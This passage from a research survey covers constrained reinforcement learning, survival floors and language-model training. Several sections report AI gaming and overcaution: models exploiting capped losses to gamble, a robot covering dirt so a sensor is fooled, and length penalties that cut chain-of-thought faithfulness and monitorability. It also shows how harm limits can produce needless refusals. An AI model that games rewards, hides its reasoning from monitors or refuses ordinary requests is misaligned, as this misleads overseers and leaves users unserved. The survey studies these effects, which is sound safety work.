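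Even if the assistant couldn't ask for detail, a bonus could guarantee that it avoids the worst outcome. The paper claims otherwise, but its condition is sufficient, not necessary. Only the moderate answer can leave the user mildly dissatisfied, so a large bonus for mild dissatisfaction would also steer the assistant away from the detailed answer. However, it would also reward the assistant for annoying people. The neutral bonus has a milder version of the same fault, since if it is large enough, the assistant will keep asking questions and never answer. The paper acknowledges that practical remedies may have such side effects.

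Whether penalties fail also depends on how they are applied. This model subtracts the penalty from the budget, so the clipping applies to it. In most reinforcement learning, the designer's program can subtract a penalty at termination regardless of the budget, and the penalty thresholds for the machine room depend on this. If the penalty includes the debt of 9 as well as the lost budget, the safe coin is best in every round. The cap is harder to remove when the agent plans directly from its own account balance, for example when somebody gives a language model money and tells it to earn as much as possible.

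A second remedy is a longer planning horizon. An agent that replanned every round as if nine more rounds remained would never flip the risky coin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. If the dangerous action rarely fails, this advantage is small, so the horizon has to be very long. A longer horizon can also replace gambling with excessive caution, so that the assistant spends many rounds asking for details at a payoff of 1 when it could average 7.

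### Five language models and the coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also described the coin game to five language models and asked which coin they would flip first. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and two were not (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

| Prompt | Three reasoning models | Two other models |
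|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds, take as much time as needed | risky | safe |
| 10 rounds, take as much time as needed | safe | safe |
| 3 rounds, answer quickly | safe | not tested |

The reasoning models therefore made the optimal first choice in both games when they had time to think. The researchers warn that they were testing whether the behaviour appears, not aiming for statistically significant results. They print one answer for each model and prompt.

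The printed answers show that a correct choice can come from faulty reasoning. In the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both calculated the values of the two plans as 6.875 (which o3 rounded to 6.88) and 6.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the risky coin for the chance of a larger bankroll, without calculating either plan's value. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full loss of 10 although the budget was only 1, so it estimated the gain from starting with the risky coin at 4.5 instead of 9. It still picked the safe coin, which gains 10.

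The ten-round game is a weak test, because anyone who compares only the coins' average payoffs will also choose the safe one. The prompt instructs the models to maximise expected returns and states that play stops when the money runs out, but it doesn't mention an owner who would pay the debt. The risky answers show that a model can find and use the cap on its losses, but not that it would do so if it knew somebody else would pay.

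### Survival bandits

The model generalises an earlier problem, the survival bandit, which Perotto and colleagues posed in *Open Problem* (2019). In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds and tries to earn as much as it can. In a survival bandit, the winnings and losses also change the agent's budget, and play stops if the budget runs out.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) show in *The Survival Bandit Problem* that the machine with the highest average payoff may not give the best chance of survival. If each machine pays 1, 0 or −1, the one with the largest difference between its probabilities of winning and losing has the highest average, but the one with the largest ratio of winning to losing gives the best chance of survival. Suppose machine A wins 20 per cent of the time and loses 5 per cent, while machine B wins 60 per cent and loses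 40 per cent. B has the higher average, 0.2 against 0.15, but an agent that starts with a budget of 3 and always plays B has a 30 per cent chance of eventual ruin, compared with 1.6 per cent for A.

Riou and colleagues therefore recommend playing for survival first, then for the highest average once the budget is large enough to make ruin unlikely. The early caution comes from having a small budget and a long horizon. Limited liability doesn't lead to gambling with these machines, because an agent with a whole-number budget can never lose more than it has. Jarne Ornia and colleagues allow losses larger than the budget, so they find gambling as well as caution.

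### Hungry birds

Biologists have studied a similar choice in animals that may starve. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an experiment in which Caraco and colleagues let yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird, choose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave a varying number with the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the steady feeder, and birds short of energy preferred the variable one. Stephens turned this into the energy-budget rule, which predicts that an animal avoids risk when it expects to meet its energy needs and seeks risk when it doesn't.

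Suppose a bird needs 10 more seeds to survive the night. It will die if it chooses a feeder that always gives 8, but has an even chance of surviving if it chooses one that gives 0 or 16 with equal probability. If the bird needed only 6 seeds, the steady feeder would be the safe choice.

The hungry bird only partly resembles the agent in the coin game. The bird gambles because it would otherwise die. The agent would certainly survive by playing safe, but it gambles because it loses so little by going bankrupt. The two also differ at the lowest budgets. The coin agent is most inclined to gamble when it has almost nothing to lose, whereas animals should become indifferent to risk when their energy is either very high or very low, according to a reformulation by Lim and colleagues that the ant paper describes.

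The animal evidence for the energy-budget rule is also weaker than the junco results alone would suggest. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* notes that the many studies testing the rule offer only weak support for it.

### Dividends and certain ruin

The dividend problem is a closer precedent, because its shareholders do have limited liability. In 1957, Bruno de Finetti asked how an insurance company should pay dividends to maximise their expected discounted total until the company fails. In his model, the company's reserves rise or fall by 1 at each step. *Convexity of ruin probability and optimal dividend strategies* (2011) describes his answer as a barrier strategy, in which the company pays out everything above a fixed level of reserves. Barrier strategies are optimal in many later models, though *On optimality of the barrier strategy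 in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) notes that they are not optimal in general.

A company that follows a barrier strategy can't build up reserves beyond the barrier. If claims can be arbitrarily large, each one has some chance of exceeding those reserves, so one eventually will. Hernández and Junca (2014) note in *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint* that minimising the probability of ruin means paying no dividends, while maximising dividends makes ruin certain whatever the initial capital.

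In their numerical example, one claim arrives per unit of time on average, the average claim is 1, premiums bring in 1.3 per unit of time and the discount rate is 0.1. The optimal barrier is 0.8, less than the average claim. A claim that arrives when reserves are at the barrier has a 45 per cent chance of bankrupting the company. A company that started with reserves of 10 and never paid a dividend would have about an 8 per cent chance of ever going bankrupt.

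Hernández and Junca add a limit on how soon ruin may come and enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a survival bonus while the company remains solvent. A larger bonus raises the barrier and postpones ruin, but ruin remains certain with any finite barrier. A strict enough limit can also be impossible to meet. In one version of the example, no dividend strategy satisfies the limit if the company starts with reserves below 4.23.

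### Unknown odds, several resources and imperfect planning

Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that they assume known odds, a single resource and perfect planning. Real agents rarely have any of these.

When the odds are unknown, there may be no best policy. Riou and colleagues prove that for any policy in a survival bandit, there are odds under which another policy does better by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent can go bankrupt while gathering the information it needs. The incentive to gamble, however, doesn't depend on precise odds. In the three-round coin game, the agent's best plan includes a risky flip whenever the risky coin's chance of winning is above 4/13, or about 31 per cent. The agent would therefore still use the coin at 35 per cent, even though it loses 3 per flip on average when losses are counted in full.

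When a machine has several vital resources, any one of them can cause the same problem. If a delivery robot can make only one more delivery before its battery fails, it gains nothing by sparing its brakes, because worn brakes would affect only later deliveries. Planning also becomes harder because the agent has to track every resource at once.

Another assumption is that the agent values every unit of money equally. *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks* (2025) studies a bank that instead maximises a utility function of its final wealth. In that model, limited liability leads the bank to hold fewer risky assets, so a cap on losses doesn't lead to gambling under every objective.

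Imperfect planning can hide the effect or cause bankruptcies unrelated to it. The reasoning models chose the safe coin when they had to answer quickly, so a system could pass its safety tests and then start gambling after its planner is upgraded. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), by contrast, models went bankrupt on bets that no perfect planner would take. Each bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the stake, so players lost an average of 10 cents per dollar. Limited liability gives a player no reason to accept such bets if it can stake only money it has.

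The prompts in that experiment could include up to five extra modules, one stating the payout and another the win rate. Across four models, the bankruptcy rate was 11.5 per cent with no modules and 59 per cent with all five, even though the full prompt gave enough information to work out that the bets lose money. Among prompts with the same number of modules, those that stated both figures had fewer bankruptcies, so knowing the odds may have helped, but models given both figures still went bankrupt.

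## Controlled experiments in simulated control

Researchers often use shared sets of simulated tasks to test how trained agents handle a floor. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The simulator records the cost of hazards separately from the reward, so researchers can compare algorithms on both. The benchmark result that Massiani and colleagues cite in favour of penalties comes from these tasks. Safety Gym's 2023 successor, Safety Gymnasium, also includes tasks in which robots must run without exceeding a speed limit.

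### Survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with each of three survival bonuses. The rest of the reward rose with forward speed and fell with effort, collisions and joints close to their limits. They trained ten agents for each bonus and left the bonus out of the test scores to make the scores comparable.

A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the agents had great difficulty finding a basic gait and tended to fall forwards, which earns a little speed reward before the run ends. With a bonus of 5, they balanced on the spot and never stepped forward.

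Even with a bonus of 5, a walker that never falls earns more than an agent that stands still, because it collects the same bonus plus the speed reward. But agents fall while they are learning to walk. Suppose walking earns 1.5 more per step than standing. At γ = 0.99, the value in this study, walking is worth the risk only if the chance of falling on each step is below 1.5 per cent with a bonus of 1, or below 0.3 per cent with a bonus of 5. With the larger bonus, a learner must therefore reduce its chance of falling to one-fifth of the level required with the smaller bonus before walking becomes the better choice.

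Agents got stuck standing still more easily when the policy chose target angles for the joints instead of forces, because one fixed set of angles holds a standing posture that collects the bonus indefinitely. For the walker, Reda and colleagues avoided this by starting the early training runs from more varied poses.

Another experiment tested how the learning algorithm should treat time limits. The simulator stops every run after 1,000 steps, even if the robot is doing well. If the algorithm treats this stop like a fall, it wrongly learns to expect no reward after step 1,000. Correcting this improved the scores, most of all for robots that often reached the time limit. A designer who uses termination as a punishment therefore has to distinguish it from a time limit.

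The bonus experiment tests three bonus values on one walker with one learning algorithm. The successful value, 1, has no special meaning, because multiplying every reward by 5 would make it 5 without changing the task.

### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

An agent can also learn by imitating an expert. In one common method, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent's reward is then either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both are higher for actions that look more like the expert's, but each extra step raises the agent's total reward under the first and lowers it under the second.

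Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, compared the two in five small grid worlds. They also trained agents with D fixed at 0.5, which makes the reward a constant 0.69 or −0.69 per step, with no information about the expert. The table shows how often the trained agents completed each task over 60 test runs.

| Reward | Reach a goal | Reach a goal behind a locked door | Open the red door out of four | Open the red door, then the blue one | Reach a goal past lava |
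|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With all-positive rewards, the agents kept episodes going until the time limit instead of reaching the goal. Jena and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that copies the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates between useless actions and expert ones. It gives up the reward for the last step but keeps collecting later ones. This earns a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the later rewards are worth about 50 times the one it gave up.

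A constant negative reward makes an agent end the run as fast as it can. In the first task, only the goal ends the run, so the agent always succeeded without any information from the expert. In the fourth task, opening the blue door ends the run whether or not the red door is open, and the agent never completed the task.

These results match the theorem of Martin and colleagues, in which the sign of the reward determines whether an ideal agent avoids or seeks death. However, the agents with all-negative rewards and a working discriminator still completed 83 to 100 per cent of their runs, because what they learned about the expert mostly outweighed the incentive to quit.

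The last row of the table uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when an action looks more like the expert's than not, and negative otherwise. An agent that goes round in circles therefore loses reward as well as gaining it. This version had the highest success rate on all three tasks where a run could end in failure, although some of the gaps are small for an experiment with three random seeds.

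### Simulated bodies that save effort

Milosevic and colleagues tested their partial-termination method on three simulated human bodies, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, that had to walk with as little muscle effort as possible. The reward was 1 minus effort, with separate limits on walking speed, the force of each footfall, joint strain and the share of muscles in use.

A body that stands still misses the minimum speed by 100 per cent, which multiplies both its current reward and its discount factor by 0.82. At γ = 0.99, standing still forever would yield a return of at most 4.3, even with no effort, compared with 80 for walking within every limit at a reward of 0.8 per step.

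Without the limits, the best policy is not to walk, since walking takes effort and adds nothing to the reward. Milosevic and colleagues left out a comparison with an agent without the limits because it would have shown only that such an agent had no reason to walk.

The comparison method was Effort Weight Adaptation, a 2025 method by Schumacher and colleagues that increases the weight on effort while the body is walking well and reduces it when performance drops. The table shows how closely each gait matched measurements of healthy people, using the best point in training for each method.

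| Muscles | Partial termination | Effort Weight Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 75.9% (after 4 million steps) | 75.8% (after 20 million) |
| 22 | 70.1% (after 31 million) | 69.3% (after 41 million) |
| 90 | 62.9% (after 21 million) | 64.6% (after 90 million) |

The two methods tied on gait score, because the differences were smaller than the variation between the three seeds. The partial-termination method reached its best score earlier, but Milosevic and colleagues warn against reading this as faster learning. Neither method trains for gait match, and the score fell again later in training. The partial-termination method also had smoother training curves, which helps an engineer decide when to stop training.

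The new method also needed extensive tuning. Milosevic and colleagues searched for the limits that gave the most human-like gait, just as Schumacher and colleagues had searched for the best reward weights. The limits are at least easier to interpret than the weights, because they have physical units such as metres per second.

In another test, the 22-muscle body was trained on survival alone. If the constant 1 in "1 minus effort" rewarded survival too weakly, this should have raised the survival probability. Instead, the probability was 0.683, compared with 0.691 for the agent that also had to save effort, and the survival-only agent exceeded its limits by more. A perfect optimiser trained only on survival would survive at least as often, so the small difference must come from noise or imperfect learning. Saving effort therefore did not measurably reduce survival in this task, though the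 test covered only one body and three seeds.

Efficiency and the limits seemed to help each other. Agents with only a minimum speed limit used more effort than agents with the full set of limits. Extra limits can only rule out options for an ideal optimiser, but they may also steer a learning agent's search away from wasteful gaits.

### Eight tasks with a cost limit

Milosevic and colleagues tested two versions of their method on Safety Gymnasium. VT-MPO builds on MPO, an algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy, and AS-SAC builds on soft actor-critic. The limit was an average cost of 25 per run. In the table, the first four tasks have speed limits and the others have hazards to avoid. Each entry gives the cost after a million training steps, with the reward in brackets.

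| Task | MPO without a limit | VT-MPO | AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 254 (1,136) | 1.3 (829) | 0.4 (2,779) |
| HalfCheetah | 979 (8,654) | 1.6 (2,021) | 0.2 (2,608) |
| Humanoid | 1.2 (2,395) | 0.3 (2,683) | 0.0 (5,549) |
| Hopper | 410 (1,643) | 0.2 (1,293) | 3.5 (681) |
| CarButton | 250 (26.0) | 303 (15.5) | 311 (0.1) |
| PointGoal | 56.5 (28.0) | 59.6 (15.6) | 57.6 (25.6) |
| RacecarCircle | 10.8 (1.1) | 7.3 (1.0) | 22.6 (26.6) |
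| PointPush | 36.3 (6.3) | 13.4 (1.8) | 80.7 (−0.3) |

VT-MPO met the limit on six tasks and AS-SAC on five. But MPO also met it on Humanoid and RacecarCircle, though it isn't designed to, so those two tasks are weak evidence for VT-MPO. The clearest successes are Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the cost fell from hundreds to less than 4. AS-SAC's high rewards are harder to interpret, because it differs from MPO in its learning algorithm as well as in how it handles the limit.

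On CarButton, both versions had a higher cost than the agent with no cost limit. After 3 million steps, AS-SAC had reduced its cost to 4.0, but its reward was −1.6, so it had learned to stay safe without doing the task. VT-MPO's cost was still 58.8. Results were better on PointGoal, where AS-SAC reached a cost of 23.3 with a reward of 18.1, and VT-MPO came close to the limit with a cost of 30.3.

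Giving violations more weight did not reliably help on CarButton. With a low weight, AS-SAC earned a reward of 11.3 with a cost of 232. A weight 20 times as high brought both to zero. With still higher weights, the cost rose again to about 140 and the reward stayed close to zero.

Part of the explanation is that the method controls survival probability, whereas the benchmark measures total cost. Milosevic and colleagues show that the two agree if the chance of having built up a cost of at least b falls exponentially from 100 per cent at b = 0. For agents trained without a limit, they found that the fitted curve starts at about 80 per cent for Ant and HalfCheetah, which is fairly close to 100, but at 21 per cent for CarButton. A CarButton agent has usually built up no cost, but any cost it has built up can be large, and the survival probability is a poor guide to its size. The method can still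 work when the fit is poor, as VT-MPO met the limit on PointPush, where the curve starts at only 3 per cent.

### How often constrained algorithms miss their limits

The same comparison tested four other constrained algorithms on all eight tasks. They exceeded the cost limit in 14 of the 32 cases. A version of MPO with a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier exceeded it on six tasks, and constrained policy optimisation on two. Some of the results within the limit were degenerate. On PointGoal, for example, one algorithm had a cost of zero but a reward of −0.1.

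*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure rate on four running tasks. Each limit was half the cost incurred by an unconstrained agent. Six existing algorithms finished training above the limit in 11 of 24 cases, by 0.4 to 20 per cent.

However, six seeds per case were too few to settle most of these results. The 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely above the limit in only two of the 11 failures, and entirely below it in only four of the 13 passes. In the other 18 cases, the true average could be on either side of the limit.

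The new method in that paper penalises the agent before it reaches the limit and increases the penalty as the agent gets closer. Its average cost was 3 to 6 per cent below the limit on all four tasks, with narrow confidence intervals. An older algorithm that also uses a barrier near the limit exceeded the limit on three of them, so an early penalty alone is not enough to keep the cost below the limit.

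Violations during training are harder to count. On two navigation tasks, Yang and colleagues found that five of the six existing algorithms fluctuated considerably around the limit. The theory of Lagrange multipliers would suggest this for at least some of them. They report that their own method stayed below the limit throughout. But their training curves for the running tasks average the latest 100 runs, which can hide a single disastrous run.

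*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) used a stricter limit of 25 on four running and swimming tasks. On Ant and HalfCheetah, two existing algorithms earned more reward than the new method but struggled to find any policy within the limit. The barrier algorithm that overshot in the tests by Yang and colleagues had a different weakness here, low reward.

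In each of these three papers, the researchers compared their own method with existing ones and judged it the best overall. The rankings therefore deserve less trust than the pattern across the papers, which is that algorithms often fail to meet the limit. Even meeting the limit does not show that an algorithm can hold a survival floor, because the limit applies to an average and a robot that breaks the speed limit keeps running.

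### Rare failures and missing dangers

Each body in the walking experiments trained for 100 million steps of 0.025 seconds each, or about 29 days of continuous movement, and a physical robot trained the same way would have to survive all the falls.

The tests are also too small to reveal rare failures. Milosevic and colleagues evaluated each walking method with ten runs for each of three seeds. If none of 30 runs ends in a fall, the true fall rate could still be nearly 10 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a fall. Simulators can easily run that many tests, but more runs can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. The simulated bodies have no soft tissue in their feet, for instance, and Milosevic and colleagues suspect this is why some footfalls look wrong.

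A good score may also be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it is already close to failure. Reda and colleagues trained a walker from the usual starting pose, in which the joints hardly vary, and it scored 2,459. It scored 644 when each joint started anywhere within 30 per cent of its range, and 10 when each joint started anywhere in its full range. An agent trained on the full range scored 585 from the same starts, so many of those poses were recoverable, but the first agent had rarely had to recover from them in training.

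### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

A breach can also go unnoticed because the reward relies on a poor sensor. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a simulated robot has 40 steps to clean a 25-cell grid with four dirty cells. It can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so both methods raise the reading by 1. Covering dirt takes one action, whereas removing it requires a trip to the bin.

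An agent trained on the sensor reading covered two units of dirt and delivered none. A second agent lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt or finished a run still carrying some, so covering a unit brought a net loss of 1 point. It covered none and delivered two of the four units. Both agents finished with a sensor reading of 23 out of 24, so someone who looked only at the sensor could not have told them apart.

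The paper also proves an accounting identity. If each covered unit and each unit still in the robot's hands at the end counts as a cost of 1, then

rise in the sensor reading = units delivered + cost.

Each delivered unit adds 1 to both the reading and the deliveries. Each covered or undelivered unit adds 1 to both the reading and the cost. An untouched unit adds nothing to any of the three. The cost therefore equals the gap between apparent cleaning (the reading) and real cleaning (the deliveries), so the designer can penalise that gap without measuring deliveries.

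Capping the cost at K would guarantee that the robot delivered at least the rise in the reading minus K. With K = 0, every unit the sensor counted would be in the bin. But a robot that never moved would also satisfy this guarantee, since the reading would not rise. The experiment used only the penalty and did not test a cap.

The reported runs don't quite match the paper's description of them. The second agent's reading rose by 3, with two deliveries and a cost of 1, so the agent must have ended the run holding a unit, although according to the text it abandoned none. The check for the first agent uses a rise of 2, but that agent's reading rose from 20 to 23, which is a rise of 3. The identity follows from the rules of the grid, so these discrepancies affect only the account of what the agents did.

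Discounting may explain the undelivered unit. The agent gains 1 as soon as it picks up dirt, but the penalty for failing to deliver it comes only at the end of the run. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 20 steps away is discounted to 0.72, so the agent still gains more than it loses by picking up the dirt and never delivering it.

Factors other than the penalty contributed to the improvement from zero deliveries to two. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote the demonstrations during training, and real cleaning fell back towards the first agent's level. The paper reports no agent trained with the demonstrations but without the penalty, so the separate effects of the demonstrations and the penalty are unknown. Both agents were trained and tested on a single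 layout. A hand-written honest policy delivered 3.6 units on average across 20 layouts, so there was room to do better.

The designer wrote the cost with both tricks in mind. If the robot could also blind the sensor, the reading would rise with no delivery and no cost, and the identity would fail. The simulator would still reveal this because it counts deliveries directly, but an operator with only the sensor would think the room was clean.

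## Controlled experiments with language models

The conflict between efficiency and a floor also arises in language models. Each token (a word or part of a word) that a model writes takes computing time, but the model's answers have to stay correct and safe. Some researchers study this conflict by changing the reward in training and measuring how the trained model behaves. Others describe a target and a limit in the prompt of an already trained model and observe what it does, but these experiments can't show the effect of a reward.

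### Three ways to reward shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of tokens long. The simplest way to shorten it is a plain length penalty. If n is the number of tokens and α is the price of each, then

reward = correct − αn,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a fixed penalty of this kind is a Lagrangian whose multiplier never changes. The formula contains no accuracy floor, so accuracy holds up only if α happens to be small enough.

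The second formula gives credit for brevity only when the answer is right:

reward = correct × (1 − αn).

Suppose a model gets an easy question right 80 per cent of the time with 4,000 tokens of reasoning and 30 per cent of the time with 100 tokens. On a hard question, the figures are 15 and 5 per cent. The table shows the average reward when α is 0.00005.

| Question and reasoning | Plain penalty | Brevity credit for right answers only |
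|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Easy, 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hard, 4,000 tokens | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Hard, 100 tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the plain penalty, the model's best policy on the hard question is to guess, because 3,900 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.195 and raise the chance of success by only 0.10. With the second formula, long reasoning is better on both questions. This formula penalises tokens only when the answer is right, so a low chance of success reduces the expected penalty as well as the expected benefit. But it still does not enforce a floor on accuracy. If α is four times as high, a quick guess on the easy question earns 0.29 and careful reasoning earns 0.16, so the optimal policy lets accuracy fall from 80 to 30 per cent.

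The third formula includes the floor. The designer asks for the shortest reasoning that keeps average accuracy at A or above, and training maximises

−E[n] + λ(E[correct] − A).

The multiplier λ is the number of tokens that one extra right answer is worth. Dividing the expression by λ gives the plain penalty again, with α = 1/λ, so the multiplier sets the penalty weight automatically but leaves the incentives unchanged. If half the questions are easy, half are hard and A is 42 per cent, the model can reason at length on the easy questions and still average 42.5 per cent while saving almost half its tokens by guessing on all the hard ones.

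*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) compares the expected score on each question with the threshold and cuts the length budget as long as the score meets it. High scores on easy questions therefore can't make up for low scores on hard ones. But if a question is so hard that no budget would bring the score up to the threshold, the constraint can't be met.

### Tokens saved and accuracy kept

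The best results suggest that many of the tokens were unnecessary. *Leash* (2025) reports cutting tokens by about 60 per cent on average in two models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, while preserving and sometimes improving accuracy. It uses an adaptive multiplier to limit length while maximising accuracy. It sets no floor on accuracy, so a tight enough token budget could still reduce it.

The learning algorithm can also reduce accuracy. *DLER* (2025) uses one of the crudest length penalties, which cuts off any response that runs too long. With a plain version of the training algorithm, its 7-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on a competition maths test. *DLER* then loosened the limits on each policy update and dropped problems that gave an unbalanced training signal. These changes recovered all of the lost accuracy while still reducing token use, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove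 that the reward has the wrong optimum.

A reward that seems to protect accuracy can still fail to do so. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) trained a model that reasons in its internal activations instead of in text. The length penalty compared right answers to the same question only with each other, and averaged zero across them. The total reward for a group of answers could therefore rise only if more of them were right. The penalty alone could still lead the model to shorten its reasoning in ways that made it less accurate.

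The likely reason is that training strengthens individual answers, not groups. A similar penalty from the developers of the Kimi models shows how this works. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give its formula as

reward = correct + βℓ,

where ℓ runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest, and wrong answers never get a positive ℓ. With β = 0.5, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. But if the longest answers are right 80 per cent of the time, they earn 0.55 on average, and the shortest ones earn more than that if they are right just 45 per cent of the time. The model can therefore gain by moving towards short answers even if its accuracy nearly halves.

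Two other methods limit the pressure to shorten. ThinkPrune, by Hou and colleagues, cuts each response off at a fixed length and checks whether what remains contains the right answer, so it gives no reward for shortening a response that already fits. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, states a target length b in the prompt and uses the reward correct − α|b − n|, where n is the length of the response. An answer 200 tokens too short loses as much as one 200 tokens too long, which discourages a collapse into very short answers. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes another method, by Su and Cardie, that adjusts the length penalty during training according to the model's accuracy, much as a multiplier would.

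### What shortening does to the written reasoning

People also read the chain of thought to check how a model reached its answer, and none of these rewards directly protects that use. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition maths with ThinkPrune, the Kimi penalty, and L1 at three target lengths, which gave 15 combinations of model and reward setting.

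They first measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the reasoning eliminates. If the observer predicts 70 per cent of answers correctly without the reasoning and 79 per cent with it, the score is 9/30, or 30 per cent. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. For example, L1 shortened the reasoning of Olmo3-7B by about 70 per cent and reduced its score from 38.4 to about 21 per cent. But shorter reasoning was not always less faithful. The Kimi penalty cut the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 65 per cent and raised its score from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent.

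Most of the loss came from models giving less consistent answers. When asked to predict diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99 per cent of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91 per cent of samples for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably matched patients' glucose levels. The training reward checked only whether maths answers were right, so it did nothing to keep answers about medical records consistent.

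Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, meaning whether a second model that reads only the reasoning can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer, and found that it declined less. When the prompt revealed a user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on a scale from 0 to 1, even with reasoning up to 70 per cent shorter. When a medical question included a misleading hint, most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three trained with an L1 target of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that followed the hint, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored it in 40 per cent, compared with 6 per cent before training.

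The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target still wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A designer therefore can't rely on a minimum number of tokens to keep the reasoning readable.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a length penalty that depended on the answer being right, and found a smaller but steady decline. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200.

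They then trained the compressed model to write reasoning that carries more information about its output. On the same kind of questions, this recovered 56 per cent of the lost rating and kept 80 per cent of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss and kept 73 per cent of the savings.

### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

Developers also want models to be as helpful as possible without giving dangerous answers. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) treats this training as a constrained problem, in which the algorithm maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, and keeps the others, such as harmlessness, above thresholds the designer sets.

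A common way to write such a limit uses an average over prompts:

maximise E[helpfulness] subject to E[harm] ≤ 0.

Here harm is a score that is positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts are ordinary and 10 ask for something dangerous. A safe answer or a refusal scores −1, and a dangerous answer scores 9. A model that answers everything, including the 10 dangerous requests, averages zero and meets the limit. The model could also add needless warnings to ordinary answers and, if the warnings lower their harm scores, give worse answers to other prompts while still meeting the limit.

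The remedy is to count only the excess on each prompt. If C(x) is the average harm of the model's answers to prompt x, the constraint becomes

E[max(0, C(x))] ≤ 0.

The 90 ordinary prompts now contribute zero instead of −90, the average is 0.9, and the model has to refuse all 10 dangerous requests. The same change turns weak regret into strong regret. Some cancellation remains, because nine safe answers to a dangerous prompt can still offset one unsafe answer to the same prompt. Applying the maximum to each answer separately removes this remaining cancellation.

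Errors in the harm score cause more unnecessary refusals under a stricter limit. If the scoring model wrongly gives 0.5 to answers on 9 of the 90 ordinary prompts, a model that refuses the dangerous requests still meets the averaged limit easily. Under the per-prompt limit, it would also have to refuse those 9, a tenth of the ordinary prompts. Because the limit is zero, the multiplier can also never decrease. Refusing everything would satisfy the constraint, and only the helpfulness reward discourages it.

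### A goal in a prompt is not a reward

The remaining experiments test models that have already been trained. The prompt gives the model a target and a limit, but the model gets no reward for hitting the target, and its parameters don't change. A violation therefore shows how earlier training carries over to a new situation. It doesn't show that the model learned to violate the limit because of the target, and a model that respects the limit here might stop doing so if it were trained on the same target.

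These tests are still useful to a designer because they show which shortcuts a model can already find. If the target were used as a training reward, any run that reached it by a forbidden route would score well, and training would strengthen that behaviour.

### Keeping a quantity near a set point

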